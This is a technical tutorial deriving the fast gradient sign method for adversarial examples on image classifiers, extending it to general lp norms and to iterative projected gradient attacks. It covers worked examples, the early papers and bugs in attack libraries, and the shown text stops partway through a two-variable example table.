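# Extending the fast gradient sign method to other norms and to iterative attacks

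## The fast gradient sign method as the solution of a linear problem

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes the input of a machine-learning classifier very slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. Inputs deliberately altered in this way are called adversarial examples, and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed FGSM as a quick way to make them. *Adversarial Robustness*, a conference tutorial by Mądry and Kolter, gives a typical example in which a network labels a photograph "pig" with 91% confidence. After a faint pattern, scaled by 0.005, is added, the network labels the picture "airliner" with 99% confidence, although it still looks like the same pig.

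Attacks on classifiers predate FGSM, and the tutorial lists work going back to 2004. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues found that deep image networks are vulnerable too, but they had to run a computationally intensive constrained optimisation for every image, whereas FGSM needs only one gradient per image.

### Classifiers, gradients and balls

A classifier takes an input x, which is a list of n numbers (for a picture, one per pixel and colour channel), and returns a score for each possible label. A loss function L turns those scores and the correct label y into a single number, which is low when the classifier gives y a high probability. Training lowers the loss by repeatedly computing its gradient with respect to the network's weights (the slope of the loss along each weight) and moving the weights a small step in the opposite direction.

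The attacker keeps the weights fixed and does the same computation on the input. The input gradient g has one entry per pixel, where g_i is the rate at which the loss rises as pixel i gets brighter. Backpropagation computes this gradient, just as it computes the gradients for training.

The attacker then adds a perturbation δ, and the classifier receives x + δ. Some limit on δ is necessary, since otherwise the attacker could just swap the pig for a photograph of an airliner. The usual limit is a norm, a measure of the size of a vector, and the attacker may use any δ in the ball of radius ε, meaning any δ whose norm is at most ε. Three norms matter most here:

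- The l∞ norm is the largest change to any one coordinate. In two dimensions its ball is a square with sides parallel to the axes, and in three a cube. Every coordinate may move by up to ε whatever the others do.
- The l2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length. Its ball is a disc, or a solid sphere.
- The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. Its ball is a diamond in two dimensions and an octahedron in three, and at each corner a single coordinate takes up the whole allowance.

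The same ε allows very different perturbations in these balls. An MNIST picture (a handwritten digit, 28 by 28 pixels) has 784 coordinates. Changing each one by 0.25 gives a perturbation with l∞ norm 0.25, l2 norm 7 and l1 norm 196.

Goodfellow and colleagues chose l∞ because of the limited precision of digital images, which often store 8 bits per pixel and so discard any difference smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range. A sensible classifier shouldn't change its answer when every pixel changes by too little for the file format to record. This argument covers only a very small ε, so they needed a different one for 0.25.

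### The attacker's problem inside the trainer's

The attacker's problem is now easy to state:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The trainer would like weights θ for which even this maximum is low. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the two problems together, with S standing for the set of perturbations the attacker may use:

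minimise over θ the average, over inputs x and labels y, of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Problems of this min-max form have a long history in robust optimisation, and Mądry and colleagues trace them back to the statistician Abraham Wald. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is adversarial training. If training brings the objective close to zero, no perturbation in S does much harm, whichever algorithm the attacker uses. However, evaluating the objective requires solving the inner problem. For a deep network, the loss is a complicated function of δ with many local maxima, and no formula gives the highest. FGSM replaces the inner problem with a simpler one that has a closed-form solution.

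### The best step for a linear loss

Close to x, a smooth loss looks like a flat slope. Linearisation means treating it as if it were one across the whole ball:

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g·δ, where g·δ = g_1δ_1 + g_2δ_2 + … + g_nδ_n.

The first term doesn't depend on δ, so the attacker only has to maximise the sum. The l∞ ball makes this easy because it limits each coordinate separately, and moving one pixel uses up none of the allowance of another. The problem falls apart into n small problems, each with one unknown: choose δ_i between −ε and ε to make g_iδ_i as large as possible. If g_i is positive the answer is +ε. If g_i is negative it is −ε. (If g_i is zero the choice makes no difference, and by convention the pixel stays where it is.) Putting the coordinates together gives

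δ = ε sign(g),

which is FGSM. Each coordinate adds ε|g_i| to the loss, so the linearised loss rises by ε times the sum of the |g_i|, or ε‖g‖₁. *Old Optimizer, New Norm*, a paper on training algorithms, has the same calculation for a step in the weights: *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (2024) gives sign(g) as the maximiser over the unit l∞ ball and ‖g‖₁ as the maximum.

The formula uses only the signs of the slopes because the constraint limits each pixel separately. Changing one pixel less doesn't allow a larger change to another, so the best perturbation changes every pixel by the full ε, which puts it at a corner of the cube. With g = (3, −0.5, 0.1) and ε = 0.1, the sign step is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) and gains 0.3 + 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.36. A step along g, scaled down to fit in the cube, is roughly (0.1, −0.017, 0.003) and gains only about 0.309, because it changes the second and third pixels by much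 less than the constraint allows.

An attacker who wants a particular wrong label t lowers the loss for t by computing its gradient and subtracting the sign step. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) presents this version and cautions that FGSM was designed to be fast rather than to find the best possible attack. The gap between the two depends on the curvature of the loss. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) proves that the sign step reaches the true maximum to within an error of order ε². This error is small for tiny ε, but the constant in front of ε² can be large. A corner of the cube lies at Euclidean distance ε√n from x, so a curvature of size c along that direction contributes about ½cε²n, where n can be in the hundreds or the hundreds of thousands.

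### Why many tiny changes add up

The same arithmetic explains why such small changes are so effective. On the attacked input, a linear unit with weights w outputs w·x + w·δ. Setting δ = ε sign(w) raises the output by ε‖w‖₁, which equals εmn if the image has n pixels and the weights have average absolute value m. The effect grows with n, while the l∞ norm of the perturbation stays at ε.

Random noise of the same size changes the output far less. If each pixel independently moves by +ε or −ε with equal probability, the contributions mostly cancel. The expected change in the output is zero, and for weights of similar size a typical change is about εm√n. The attack gives all n contributions the same sign, which makes the effect √n times larger. This factor is 28 for MNIST and about 388 for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels.

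*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) corrects the claim that the growth is proportional to n. That would be true only if m stayed fixed as n increased, but m usually shrinks, because the standard initial weights scale like 1/√n to keep signals at the same strength from layer to layer. εmn therefore grows like √n, and the paper proves the same rate for a wide class of deep networks before training. To test trained networks, the researchers enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures (small colour photographs in ten classes) from 32 to up to 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, and trained a network at each size. The average l1 norm of the input gradient still grew in proportion to √n after training, though strong adversarial training reduced the growth and eventually broke the √n scaling.

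Copied pixels add no detail, so results from them may not hold for real high-resolution pictures. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, instead shrank large photographs to four sizes between 64 and 400 pixels a side. Across 192 networks, attacks tended to need a smaller mean squared change per pixel as the resolution rose. They leave open whether geometry, the data or the design of the networks is responsible, so the result is consistent with the linear account but does not rule out other explanations.

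### Logistic regression, where the formula is exact

In one familiar model FGSM involves no approximation at all. Logistic regression separates two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, with a single linear score w·x + b. Its loss is log(1 + e^(−M)), where M = y(w·x + b) is the margin, positive when the answer is right. A perturbation changes the margin by y(w·δ) and affects the loss in no other way. Since the loss always rises as the margin falls, the most harmful δ is the one that lowers the margin most, namely δ = −εy sign(w), and it lowers the margin by exactly ε‖w‖₁. The input gradient is a positive number times −yw, so ε sign(g) is that same perturbation. The worst-case loss is therefore

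log(1 + e^(−M + ε‖w‖₁)).

*Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues, 2025) gives this form. In the expression Goodfellow and colleagues printed, y also multiplies the ε‖w‖₁ term, which is correct only when y = +1.

The method gives the exact worst-case perturbation and the exact fall in the margin, but not the exact rise in the loss. The loss is curved and rises by more than the linearisation predicts, though never by more than ε‖w‖₁. With three or more classes, the perturbation is no longer exact either, because each wrong class has a separate margin with its own weights, and usually no single δ is the worst for all of them at once.

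### The results of 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues ran FGSM on several models of the time, including a softmax classifier and a maxout network. A softmax classifier extends logistic regression to more than two classes, and a maxout network is a deep network in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions.

| Model | Data | ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
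| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s against 7s | 0.25 | 99% | – |
| Shallow softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, preprocessed | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

Without an attack, the logistic regression model got 1.6% of the 3s and 7s wrong, and a maxout network of the kind used in the paper got about 1% of all digits wrong.

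These numbers are of historical interest, and their radii need careful interpretation. A change of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 is plainly visible, but Goodfellow and colleagues justified it by arguing that MNIST pixels are in effect either ink or blank, and that people read the altered digits without difficulty. The CIFAR-10 radius applies to preprocessed data with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it isn't a tenth of the ordinary pixel range. None of these models had any defence. For the deep networks, the error under FGSM is only a lower bound on the error that a better attack could cause.

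Goodfellow and colleagues used these results to argue that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are built from nearly linear parts. Designers choose such parts because they make networks easy to train, but they also make networks easy to attack with a linear method. Others had suspected that the cause was the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. To support the linear explanation, Goodfellow and colleagues moved one digit along the FGSM direction and plotted the network's ten scores, which formed very straight segments. They also attacked a radial basis function network, a model that responds only near stored reference points and is far from linear. Its error was still 55.4%, but its average confidence in its mistakes was 1.2%. These experiments make a good case that linearity is enough to produce adversarial examples. They are weaker evidence that the loss is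 linear across the whole cube, because the plot follows one line from one picture. Researchers have since proposed many rival explanations, and *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) lists the linear account as the first of several.

### What the formula assumes

FGSM assumes that the perturbation set is an l∞ ball and that the loss is nearly linear across it. The sign appears only because the l∞ ball limits each coordinate separately. We can choose another norm and use the same linear approximation to find the best step for it. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) derives a step for general lp norms that reduces to FGSM at p = ∞.

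Whether a network is nearly linear depends on the network and the radius. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves that near-linearity holds well enough in two-class convolutional networks with random weights, where the sign of the output decides the class. With high probability, the output at x is at most some constant a in size, the gradient of the output has length at least C, and the gradient changes by no more than C/3 within Euclidean distance 2a/C. Following the gradient for that distance moves the output by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3, which is enough to flip its sign. A longer argument shows that a single straight step also works. However, the theorem is limited to l2 distance and to untrained networks of constant depth with smooth activations, which excludes the common ReLU.

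For trained networks, the evidence for the linear approximation depends on the radius. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 networks at 0.5% of the pixel range and found that the average size of the input gradient predicted vulnerability almost perfectly, as it should if the linear term dominates. Mądry and colleagues searched the ball with repeated small steps and found harmful perturbations whose inner product with g was negative, which by the linear formula should have lowered the loss. The perturbations also aligned less with the gradient as they grew. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured the surfaces on which two classes tie and found them curved, though flatter after adversarial training.

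The linear approximation therefore has to be tested or improved. A rough test is to evaluate the network once more and compare the actual rise in the loss, L(x + δ, y) − L(x, y), with the predicted ε‖g‖₁. A large gap means that the gradient at x predicts the loss poorly in the rest of the ball, but a small gap shows only that the prediction is accurate at the corner FGSM picked. The usual way to improve the approximation is to take a shorter step and compute the gradient again.

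## Deriving the one-step attack for any norm

FGSM maximises the linearised gain g·δ over an l∞ ball. If a different norm limits the attacker, only the ball changes, and the problem becomes

maximise g·δ over all δ with ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε,

where ‖δ‖_p = (|δ_1|^p + … + |δ_n|^p)^(1/p) for any p ≥ 1. The l2 and l1 norms are the cases p = 2 and p = 1, and the l∞ norm is the limit as p grows. For any p below ∞ the coordinates share one allowance, so the attacker can no longer treat each pixel separately and has to decide how much to spend on each.

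### The best gain and the step that reaches it

The dual norm of g is the largest value of g·v over all v in the unit ball. *Learning with a Strong Adversary* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2015) uses this definition to treat all norms at once. Every δ in the ball of radius ε is ε times some v in the unit ball, so the largest possible gain is ε times the dual norm of g.

To compute the dual norm of an l_p norm with p strictly between 1 and ∞, let q be the number for which 1/p + 1/q = 1. This pairs p = 2 with q = 2, and p = 4 with q = 4/3. Hölder's inequality then gives

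g·δ ≤ ‖g‖_q ‖δ‖_p.

The proof is short, and it also produces the attack. For any two non-negative numbers a and b, Young's inequality gives ab ≤ a^p/p + b^q/q, with equality exactly when a^p = b^q. Put u_i = |δ_i|/‖δ‖_p and h_i = |g_i|/‖g‖_q, so that the u_i^p sum to 1 and so do the h_i^q. Applying Young's inequality to each pair and adding up gives

u_1h_1 + … + u_nh_n ≤ 1/p + 1/q = 1,

and multiplying by the two norms gives Hölder's inequality.

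An attacker who wants the full gain needs equality at every coordinate. This requires δ_i to have the same sign as g_i, and u_i^p to equal h_i^q, which means u_i = h_i^(q/p). Since q/p = q − 1, the best perturbation is

δ_i = ε sign(g_i) (|g_i| / ‖g‖_q)^(q−1),

and it gains exactly ε‖g‖_q. As a check, p(q − 1) = q, so the p-th powers of the |δ_i| add up to ε^p and the perturbation uses the whole radius.

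*A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* derives the same formula with Lagrange multipliers, which shows where the exponent comes from. Raising |δ_i| slightly uses up the allowance at a rate proportional to |δ_i|^(p−1) and increases the loss at the rate |g_i|. At the best perturbation, the ratio of these rates is the same for every coordinate with a nonzero gradient, because otherwise the attacker could increase the loss by shifting some of the allowance from one coordinate to another. Hence |δ_i| is proportional to |g_i|^(1/(p−1)), and 1/(p−1) equals q − 1. The attacker spreads the perturbation out when p is large, because a big change to one coordinate uses up too much of the allowance, and puts nearly all of it into the coordinates with the steepest gradients when p is close to 1.

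### One gradient under four norms

Take g = (0.6, −0.3, 0.1, 0) and a radius of 1. (For a realistic radius, multiply the perturbations and the gains by ε.)

| p | q | Exponent q − 1 | Best perturbation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 1 | 0 | (1, −1, 1, 0) | 1.0 |
| 4 | 4/3 | 1/3 | (0.905, −0.719, 0.498, 0) | 0.809 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | (0.885, −0.442, 0.147, 0) | 0.678 |
| 1 | ∞ | ∞ | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.6 |

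At p = ∞ the exponent is 0, so the perturbation depends only on the signs of the slopes, which gives FGSM. At p = 2 the perturbation is g divided by its length, which is the ordinary direction of steepest ascent. At p = 4 the perturbation lies between these two. The first slope is six times the third, but the first change is only 1.8 times the third change.

The case p = 1 is a limit, and it's easier to derive directly. The sum of the g_iδ_i is at most the largest |g_i| times the sum of the |δ_i|, which is at most ε. The attacker reaches this bound by changing only the coordinate with the largest |g_i|, moving it by ε in the direction of the sign of g_i, so the best gain is ε times the largest |g_i|.

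Geometrically, the attack picks the point where a plane perpendicular to g, moving in the direction of g, last touches the ball. For the l∞ cube, this is generally a corner, where every coordinate is at its limit. For the l2 sphere, it is the point in the direction of g, and for the l1 diamond, it is a corner on one of the axes.

The gains in the table rise with p only because the norm balls of equal radius are nested. A perturbation with l1 norm 1 has l2 norm at most 1, and one with l2 norm 1 has l∞ norm at most 1, so the l∞ attacker has the most perturbations to choose from. The table isn't evidence that l∞ attacks are stronger in any other sense.

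### Ties, zero slopes and working code

The best perturbation is unique for p strictly between 1 and ∞, provided g isn't zero everywhere, but it may not be for p = 1 or p = ∞. If g = (0.6, −0.6, 0.1, 0) and p = 1, the perturbations (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, −1, 0, 0) and (0.5, −0.5, 0, 0) all gain 0.6, as does any other split between the first two coordinates with the same signs. As p decreases towards 1, the perturbation given by the general formula approaches the equal split.

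For any finite p, a coordinate with zero slope is left unchanged. The attacker can choose that coordinate's change freely only when p = ∞, which is the FGSM case. When the whole gradient is zero, the formula divides by zero, and all directions are equally good under the linear approximation.

The function `optimize_linear` in IRT SystemX's *Source code for advertrain.dependencies.cleverhans.utils* solves the problem correctly for l∞, l2 and l1. It splits the l1 allowance equally among tied coordinates and does not change coordinates with slope zero. For l2, it avoids division by zero by never dividing by less than 10^(−6), so a gradient shorter than that produces a step shorter than ε. For l1, it checks that the unit perturbation has norm exactly 1, so an all-zero gradient stops the program with an error.

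SecML-Torch's *Source code for secmlt.optimization.gradient_processing* also shares the l1 allowance equally, but it takes the largest entry across the whole batch of images. This is correct for a single image, but with several, only an image containing the overall largest entry is perturbed.

A different l1 mistake is easier to make because it carries over a habit from l2. Dividing g by its l2 norm gives a step of l2 norm 1, so a programmer may divide g by its l1 norm to get a step of l1 norm 1. The result lies in the l1 ball, so checking the size of the perturbation won't catch the mistake, but it isn't the best step in the ball. In the example ‖g‖₁ = 1, so the step is g itself, (0.6, −0.3, 0.1, 0), which gains 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46, while changing only the first coordinate, by 1, gains 0.6.

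ego-thales, in *L¹ FGM is wrong + extend to all p >= 1*, reported this error in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a Python library of attacks and defences (FGM, the fast gradient method, is the general-norm version of FGSM). The report has the right diagnosis and the right replacement. It prints the gain of the faulty step as ‖g‖₂/‖g‖₁, though, where the numerator should be squared. The correct expression, ‖g‖₂²/‖g‖₁, can never exceed the largest |g_i|, because each g_i² is at most |g_i| times that largest entry.

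The shortfall can be much larger than in the four-coordinate example. If the 3,072 entries of a CIFAR-10 gradient behaved like independent draws from a normal distribution, the faulty step would gain only about a third of what the best l1 step gains. Anyone who tested a network with the faulty step could easily have overestimated the network's robustness. In *[FIX + Enhancement] FGM and PGD*, eliegoudout proposed a correction that implements the general formula for every p ≥ 1, writing the exponent as q/p. The release notes for Trusted-AI's *ART 1.18.0* list that change as both a fix to gradient scaling and new support for all norms.

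Even the correct l1 step has a practical weakness because it changes only one pixel. If that pixel is already at the end of its valid range, the step is useless, so *Mind the Box* (2021) works with the part of the l1 ball that lies inside the pixel limits. CleverHans, another attack library, raises an error if a user tries to iterate the l1 step.

### Three papers from November 2015

Three groups arrived at this view of FGSM within the same month, less than a year after the original paper.

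Huang and colleagues formulated the attacker's problem for an arbitrary norm and solved it for l2, l∞ and l1. They also asked how small a perturbation can be and still change the label. In the linear approximation, a perturbation must close the gap between the probabilities of the correct class y and a wrong class j. The smallest perturbation that does this has a norm equal to the gap divided by the dual norm of the difference between the two classes' gradients.

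In *Understanding Adversarial Training*, Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015) approached the problem through robust optimisation, which seeks a solution that still works well under the worst data in an "uncertainty set". They surrounded each training example with a norm ball, linearised the loss, and identified the attacker's move under the l1, l2 and l∞ norms as the steepest ascent step, which is standard in convex optimisation. FGSM is the l∞ case. They used the l1 step to change a single pixel in MNIST digits, and in several cases this made a network with 99.09% test accuracy misclassify the digit.

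Only *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, by Lyu, Huang and Liang, gave the formula for general p. Its printed special case for p = 1 contains a slip, however. It adds the full radius to the coordinate whose slope is largest, with neither an absolute value nor a sign. For the gradient (−0.6, 0.3, −0.1, 0) that rule raises the second coordinate and gains 0.3, while lowering the first would gain 0.6. The rule also gives the full radius to every tied coordinate, which takes the perturbation outside the ball. The correct version is

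δ_k = ε sign(g_k) for one k at which |g_k| is largest, and δ_i = 0 everywhere else.

The general result in Lyu and colleagues' derivation is sound, because the line above the slip still has both the sign and the absolute value. Huang and colleagues also dropped the sign in their l1 case. Their formulas for lowering the probability of the true label are missing a minus sign too, so as printed they raise it.

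### The gradient penalty

Substituting the best step into the linearised loss gives L(x, y) + ε‖g‖_q. Replacing the inner maximum with this value in training therefore means minimising the ordinary loss plus ε times the dual norm of the input gradient. For an l∞ attacker, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. For an l2 attacker it is the gradient's Euclidean length, and for an l1 attacker it is the largest absolute value among the entries.

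Lyu and colleagues preferred the l2 version. They thought the l1 penalty unnatural because it doesn't treat all directions alike, and they disliked the l∞ penalty because it acts on only one coordinate. I think their preference is reasonable for a general-purpose regulariser, but for security the right penalty depends on the attacker's limit.

Lowering the penalty directly requires differentiating the input gradient with respect to the weights, which is a second derivative. The trainer can avoid this, with less computation, by computing δ, holding it fixed, and taking an ordinary training step on x + δ. Huang and colleagues justify this with the general result that, under mild conditions, the derivative of a maximum with respect to the weights equals the derivative at the maximising perturbation, with that perturbation held constant. To first order in ε, the two methods change the weights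 in the same way. The second method needs two backpropagation passes for each example, and Lyu and colleagues and Shaham and colleagues both estimate that it roughly doubles the training time.

Huang and colleagues show that the exact worst-case loss for logistic regression carries over to any norm, with ε‖w‖_q replacing ε‖w‖₁. They point out that, unlike an ordinary penalty on the weights, the extra loss caused by the attacker does not keep growing as the weights grow. With one input x = 1, label y = 1 and radius 0.5, the extra loss is about 0.19 at w = 2 but only about 0.007 at w = 10, because the model then classifies the point so confidently that the attacker can hardly affect the loss.

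### What the 2015 experiments measured

All three groups trained networks on perturbed inputs but tested them differently, and none of the tests settles which norm is best.

Lyu and colleagues mostly measured ordinary test error. On MNIST with the pixel layout ignored, a maxout network got 0.94% of digits wrong. Training with l∞ perturbations had lowered this to 0.84% in the original FGSM work, and training with l2 perturbations of radius 1 lowered it to 0.78%. The last two results differ by six images out of 10,000, too few to rank the norms. Goodfellow and colleagues also reached 0.78% later, with a changed network and stopping rule. On CIFAR-10, l2 training lowered the error of a small convolutional network from 12.93% to 12.28%.

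To test robustness, Lyu and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the test images. At a standard deviation of 0.3, l2 training reduced the maxout network's MNIST error from 2.42% to 1.29% and a convolutional network's from 20.17% to 14.36%. On CIFAR-10, the error at the same noise level was 16.88% without the extra training and 16.80% with it. They ran no adversarial attack on the trained networks, so these results are evidence about regularisation and about robustness to random noise, a far weaker test than an attack.

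Shaham and colleagues did use adversarial examples. They attacked a normally trained network with all three steps and kept the images that fooled it, 1,203 for MNIST and 1,712 for CIFAR-10. Then they trained new networks with each norm and tested them on the same images:

| Training perturbation | Accuracy on the MNIST set | Accuracy on the CIFAR-10 set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| l1 | 33.83% | 56.31% |
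| l2 | 76.55% | 59.92% |
| l∞ | 79.96% | 65.01% |

The zeros in the first row hold by construction. The other rows show how well attacks aimed at one network transfer to another, and these are easier to resist than attacks aimed at the network under test. Shaham and colleagues also ran FGSM directly against each new network, and the trained networks held up better than the normal one. But they don't state the radii they trained with, and l∞ may have performed best only because its perturbations were larger.

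Huang and colleagues made a new one-step attack for every network they tested. On a two-layer MNIST network at l2 length 1.5, accuracy under attack rose from 20.1% after normal training to 84.4% after training with FGSM and 86.7% after training with l2 steps. On CIFAR-10 at length 0.5, the corresponding figures were 42.0%, 74.5% and 76.0%. A normally trained CIFAR-10 network with batch normalisation, a layer that rescales the activations, scored 74.7% under the same attack. This result calls for caution, because a single gradient step can't show whether the network was more robust or its gradients were a poor guide for the attacker.

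### Why the sign step looked weak in l2

Huang and colleagues also compared the attacks themselves. They rescaled every perturbation to the same l2 length and attacked normally trained networks, and the step along g did more damage than the sign step each time:

| Network | l2 length | Accuracy without attack | Under the sign step | Under the l2 step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers, MNIST | 1.5 | 97.7% | 28.7% | 20.1% |
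| LeNet (a small convolutional network), MNIST | 1.5 | 99.1% | 80.8% | 51.9% |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 85.0% | 51.0% | 42.0% |

They concluded that their method was stronger than FGSM under the same magnitude of perturbation. That's true if magnitude means l2 length, and it follows from the derivation, because each step is optimal only for its own norm's ball. The four-coordinate example shows this for all three norms. In the next table, each row is one direction, and each column scales it to size 1 in a different norm.

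| Direction | Gain at l∞ size 1 | Gain at l2 size 1 | Gain at l1 size 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| sign(g) | **1.0** | 0.577 | 0.333 |
| g | 0.767 | **0.678** | 0.46 |
| Steepest coordinate only | 0.6 | 0.6 | **0.6** |

Each direction wins in exactly one column. (The 0.46 in the last column is the faulty l1 step again.)

Under an l2 constraint, the sign step is weaker than a step along the gradient because it moves as far along nearly flat coordinates as along steep ones. If no slope is zero, a sign step of l2 length r increases the linearized loss by r‖g‖₁/√n, while a step of the same length along g increases it by r‖g‖₂. The two are equal only when all the slopes have the same magnitude. If the slopes are roughly normally distributed around zero, the sign step achieves about 80% of the possible increase, and less if a few pixels have much steeper slopes than the rest. This could be why the gap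 was so wide for LeNet on MNIST, where much of each picture is blank background, though accuracy under attack also depends on curvature and on how close each image lies to the decision boundary.

Had Huang and colleagues fixed the largest change per pixel instead, the linear approximation would have favoured FGSM.

### Comparing radii across norms

The cube ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε contains the Euclidean ball of radius ε and fits inside the Euclidean ball of radius ε√n, with its corners on the larger ball's surface. For CIFAR-10 images, n = 3,072. At the common l∞ radius of 8/255, about 0.031, the corners are at l2 distance 1.74 and l1 distance 96 from the center.

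These inclusions give guarantees in both directions, but one is much more useful than the other. A network that withstands every perturbation of l2 length at most 1.74 also withstands every l∞ perturbation of size at most 8/255. Robustness at l∞ radius 8/255, however, implies l2 robustness only up to length 0.031. For example, raising a single colour channel of one pixel from 0 to 1 is a perturbation of l2 length 1, which is well inside the l2 ball of radius 1.74 but far outside the l∞ ball of radius 8/255.

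There are two other reasonable ways to convert the radius, and neither is uniquely correct. Lyu and colleagues kept the root-mean-square change per coordinate constant. They used an l2 radius of 1 on MNIST, which has 784 coordinates, and multiplied it by √(3,072/784) to get about 2 for CIFAR-10. One could also choose the l2 radius at which the two attacks achieve the same linearised gain, which is ε‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂. In the four-coordinate example this is 1.47ε, compared with 2ε for the corner of the cube. This radius depends on the gradient, so it varies across images and networks.

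It is still worth converting perturbation sizes to the same norm before comparing numbers from two papers. A sign step with l2 length 1.5 on MNIST, as in Huang and colleagues' experiments, changes each pixel by about 0.054 if every pixel changes. Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.25 per pixel, nearly five times as much.

### The error of the linear step

The order-ε² error of the sign step has a counterpart in every norm. Suppose the loss is smooth enough that, everywhere in the ball, it differs from its linearisation by at most ½c‖δ‖_p² for some constant c. Then no perturbation in the ball can raise the loss by more than

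ε‖g‖_q + ½cε²,

and the one-step attack raises it by at least

ε‖g‖_q − ½cε².

The attack therefore falls short of the true maximum by at most cε². Halving ε halves the linear gain and quarters this bound, so as long as g isn't zero, no other method can do much better for a small enough ε.

At a fixed ε, the bound may guarantee nothing. In the example with p = ∞, let c = 10. At ε = 0.01, the linear gain is 0.01 and the shortfall is at most 0.001, a tenth of the gain. At ε = 0.1, the linear gain and the bound on the shortfall are both 0.1, so the step might miss most of the possible damage. The constant c also depends on the norm and can be up to n times as large for l∞ as for l2. In ReLU networks, slopes jump wherever a unit switches on or off, and there may be no such constant across a jump.

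The linear prediction is especially unreliable when gradients are small. In the logistic regression example with w = 10, x = 1 and radius 0.5, the linearisation predicts that the loss will rise by 0.00023, but it actually rises by 0.0067, about 29 times as much. The attack still finds the worst perturbation in this example because the score is linear. In a deep network, the direction of steepest ascent can change within the ball, and an attacker who computes only one gradient cannot follow it.

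## Taking many small steps: the basic iterative method and projected gradient descent

An iterative attack moves a distance α shorter than ε, computes the gradient again at the new point, and repeats. Each step solves the one-step problem over a ball of radius α around the current point. With steps of ε/10, the bound on each step's curvature error is a hundredth of the bound for one step of size ε, so the total error over ten steps is at most a tenth of that bound. The linear prediction is therefore more accurate along the path, but the path is not guaranteed to end at the point with the highest loss in the ε-ball.

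### The algorithm line by line

The attacker chooses a radius ε, a step size α and a number of steps K, and then follows these instructions:

1. Start with δ = 0, or draw δ at random from the ball.
2. Compute g, the gradient of the loss at x + δ.
3. Add the steepest ascent step of size α to δ.
4. If δ is now outside the ball, replace it with the nearest point inside (the projection).
5. Adjust δ so that every pixel of x + δ lies between 0 and 1 (the box constraint).
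6. After K steps, stop and output x + δ. Otherwise go back to line 2.

Lines 3 and 4 depend on the norm:

| Norm | Step | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| l∞ | δ + α sign(g) | Cut off each entry of δ at −ε and ε |
| l2 | δ + α g/‖g‖₂ | If ‖δ‖₂ > ε, multiply δ by ε/‖δ‖₂ |

In the lecture slides *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*, Cevher (2023) gives clipping as the projection onto the l∞ ball. This works because squared Euclidean distance is a sum over coordinates and the l∞ ball limits each coordinate separately, so the nearest point takes the nearest allowed value in each coordinate. For the l2 ball, the nearest point lies on the line from δ to the centre, so the attacker only has to shorten δ. Projecting onto the l1 ball is more complicated.

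Under an l∞ limit, one clipping operation enforces both the norm limit and the box constraint, because pixel i may lie anywhere between the larger of 0 and x_i − ε and the smaller of 1 and x_i + ε. Under an l2 limit, clipping the pixels after rescaling δ never lengthens it, so the result stays in the ball, but it may not be the permitted point nearest to where the step landed. Suppose ε = 0.5, the first of two pixels can rise by only 0.1, and a step has taken δ to (1, 1). Rescaling gives (0.354, 0.354) and clipping then gives (0.1, 0.354), but the nearest permitted point is about (0.1, 0.49). If α is small, further steps recover most of the difference.

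A step can overshoot a peak in the loss, so the last δ isn't always the best one. The attacker can keep the δ with the highest loss seen so far, or stop as soon as the network misclassifies the input. Each step takes about as much computation as a complete FGSM attack, because nearly all of the computation is for the gradient.

Two published versions of the algorithm need correcting before use. The update printed by Mądry and colleagues evaluates the gradient at the original x in every step. Taken literally, it would repeat the first direction, and from δ = 0 it would end at the FGSM corner. *Max-Loss Attacks and Regularized Attacks* (Chan, 2020) clearly derives the iteration as repeated linearisation, but centres the ball on the latest point instead of on x. Ten steps with a radius of 8/255 could then change a pixel by 80/255, and only the box constraint would limit the total.

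### A loss with two variables

A small example shows what the second gradient adds. Let the perturbation be (a, b), let both entries lie between −1 and 1, and let the loss be

a + 0.2b − ab.

Its gradient is (1 − b, 0.2 − a), which equals (1, 0.2) at the origin. Both slopes are positive there, so FGSM moves to (1, 1). The linearisation predicts a loss of 1.2, but the actual loss is 0.2, because the term −ab takes away 1. Sign steps of size 0.25 from the same start take a different route:

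| Step | Point | Gradient at that point | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (1, 0.2) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.75, −0.05) | 0.2375 |
| 2 | (0.5, 0) | (1, −0.3) | 0.5 |
| 3 | (0.75, −0.25) | (1.25, −0.55) | 0.8875 |
| 4 | (1, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.8) | 1.4 |
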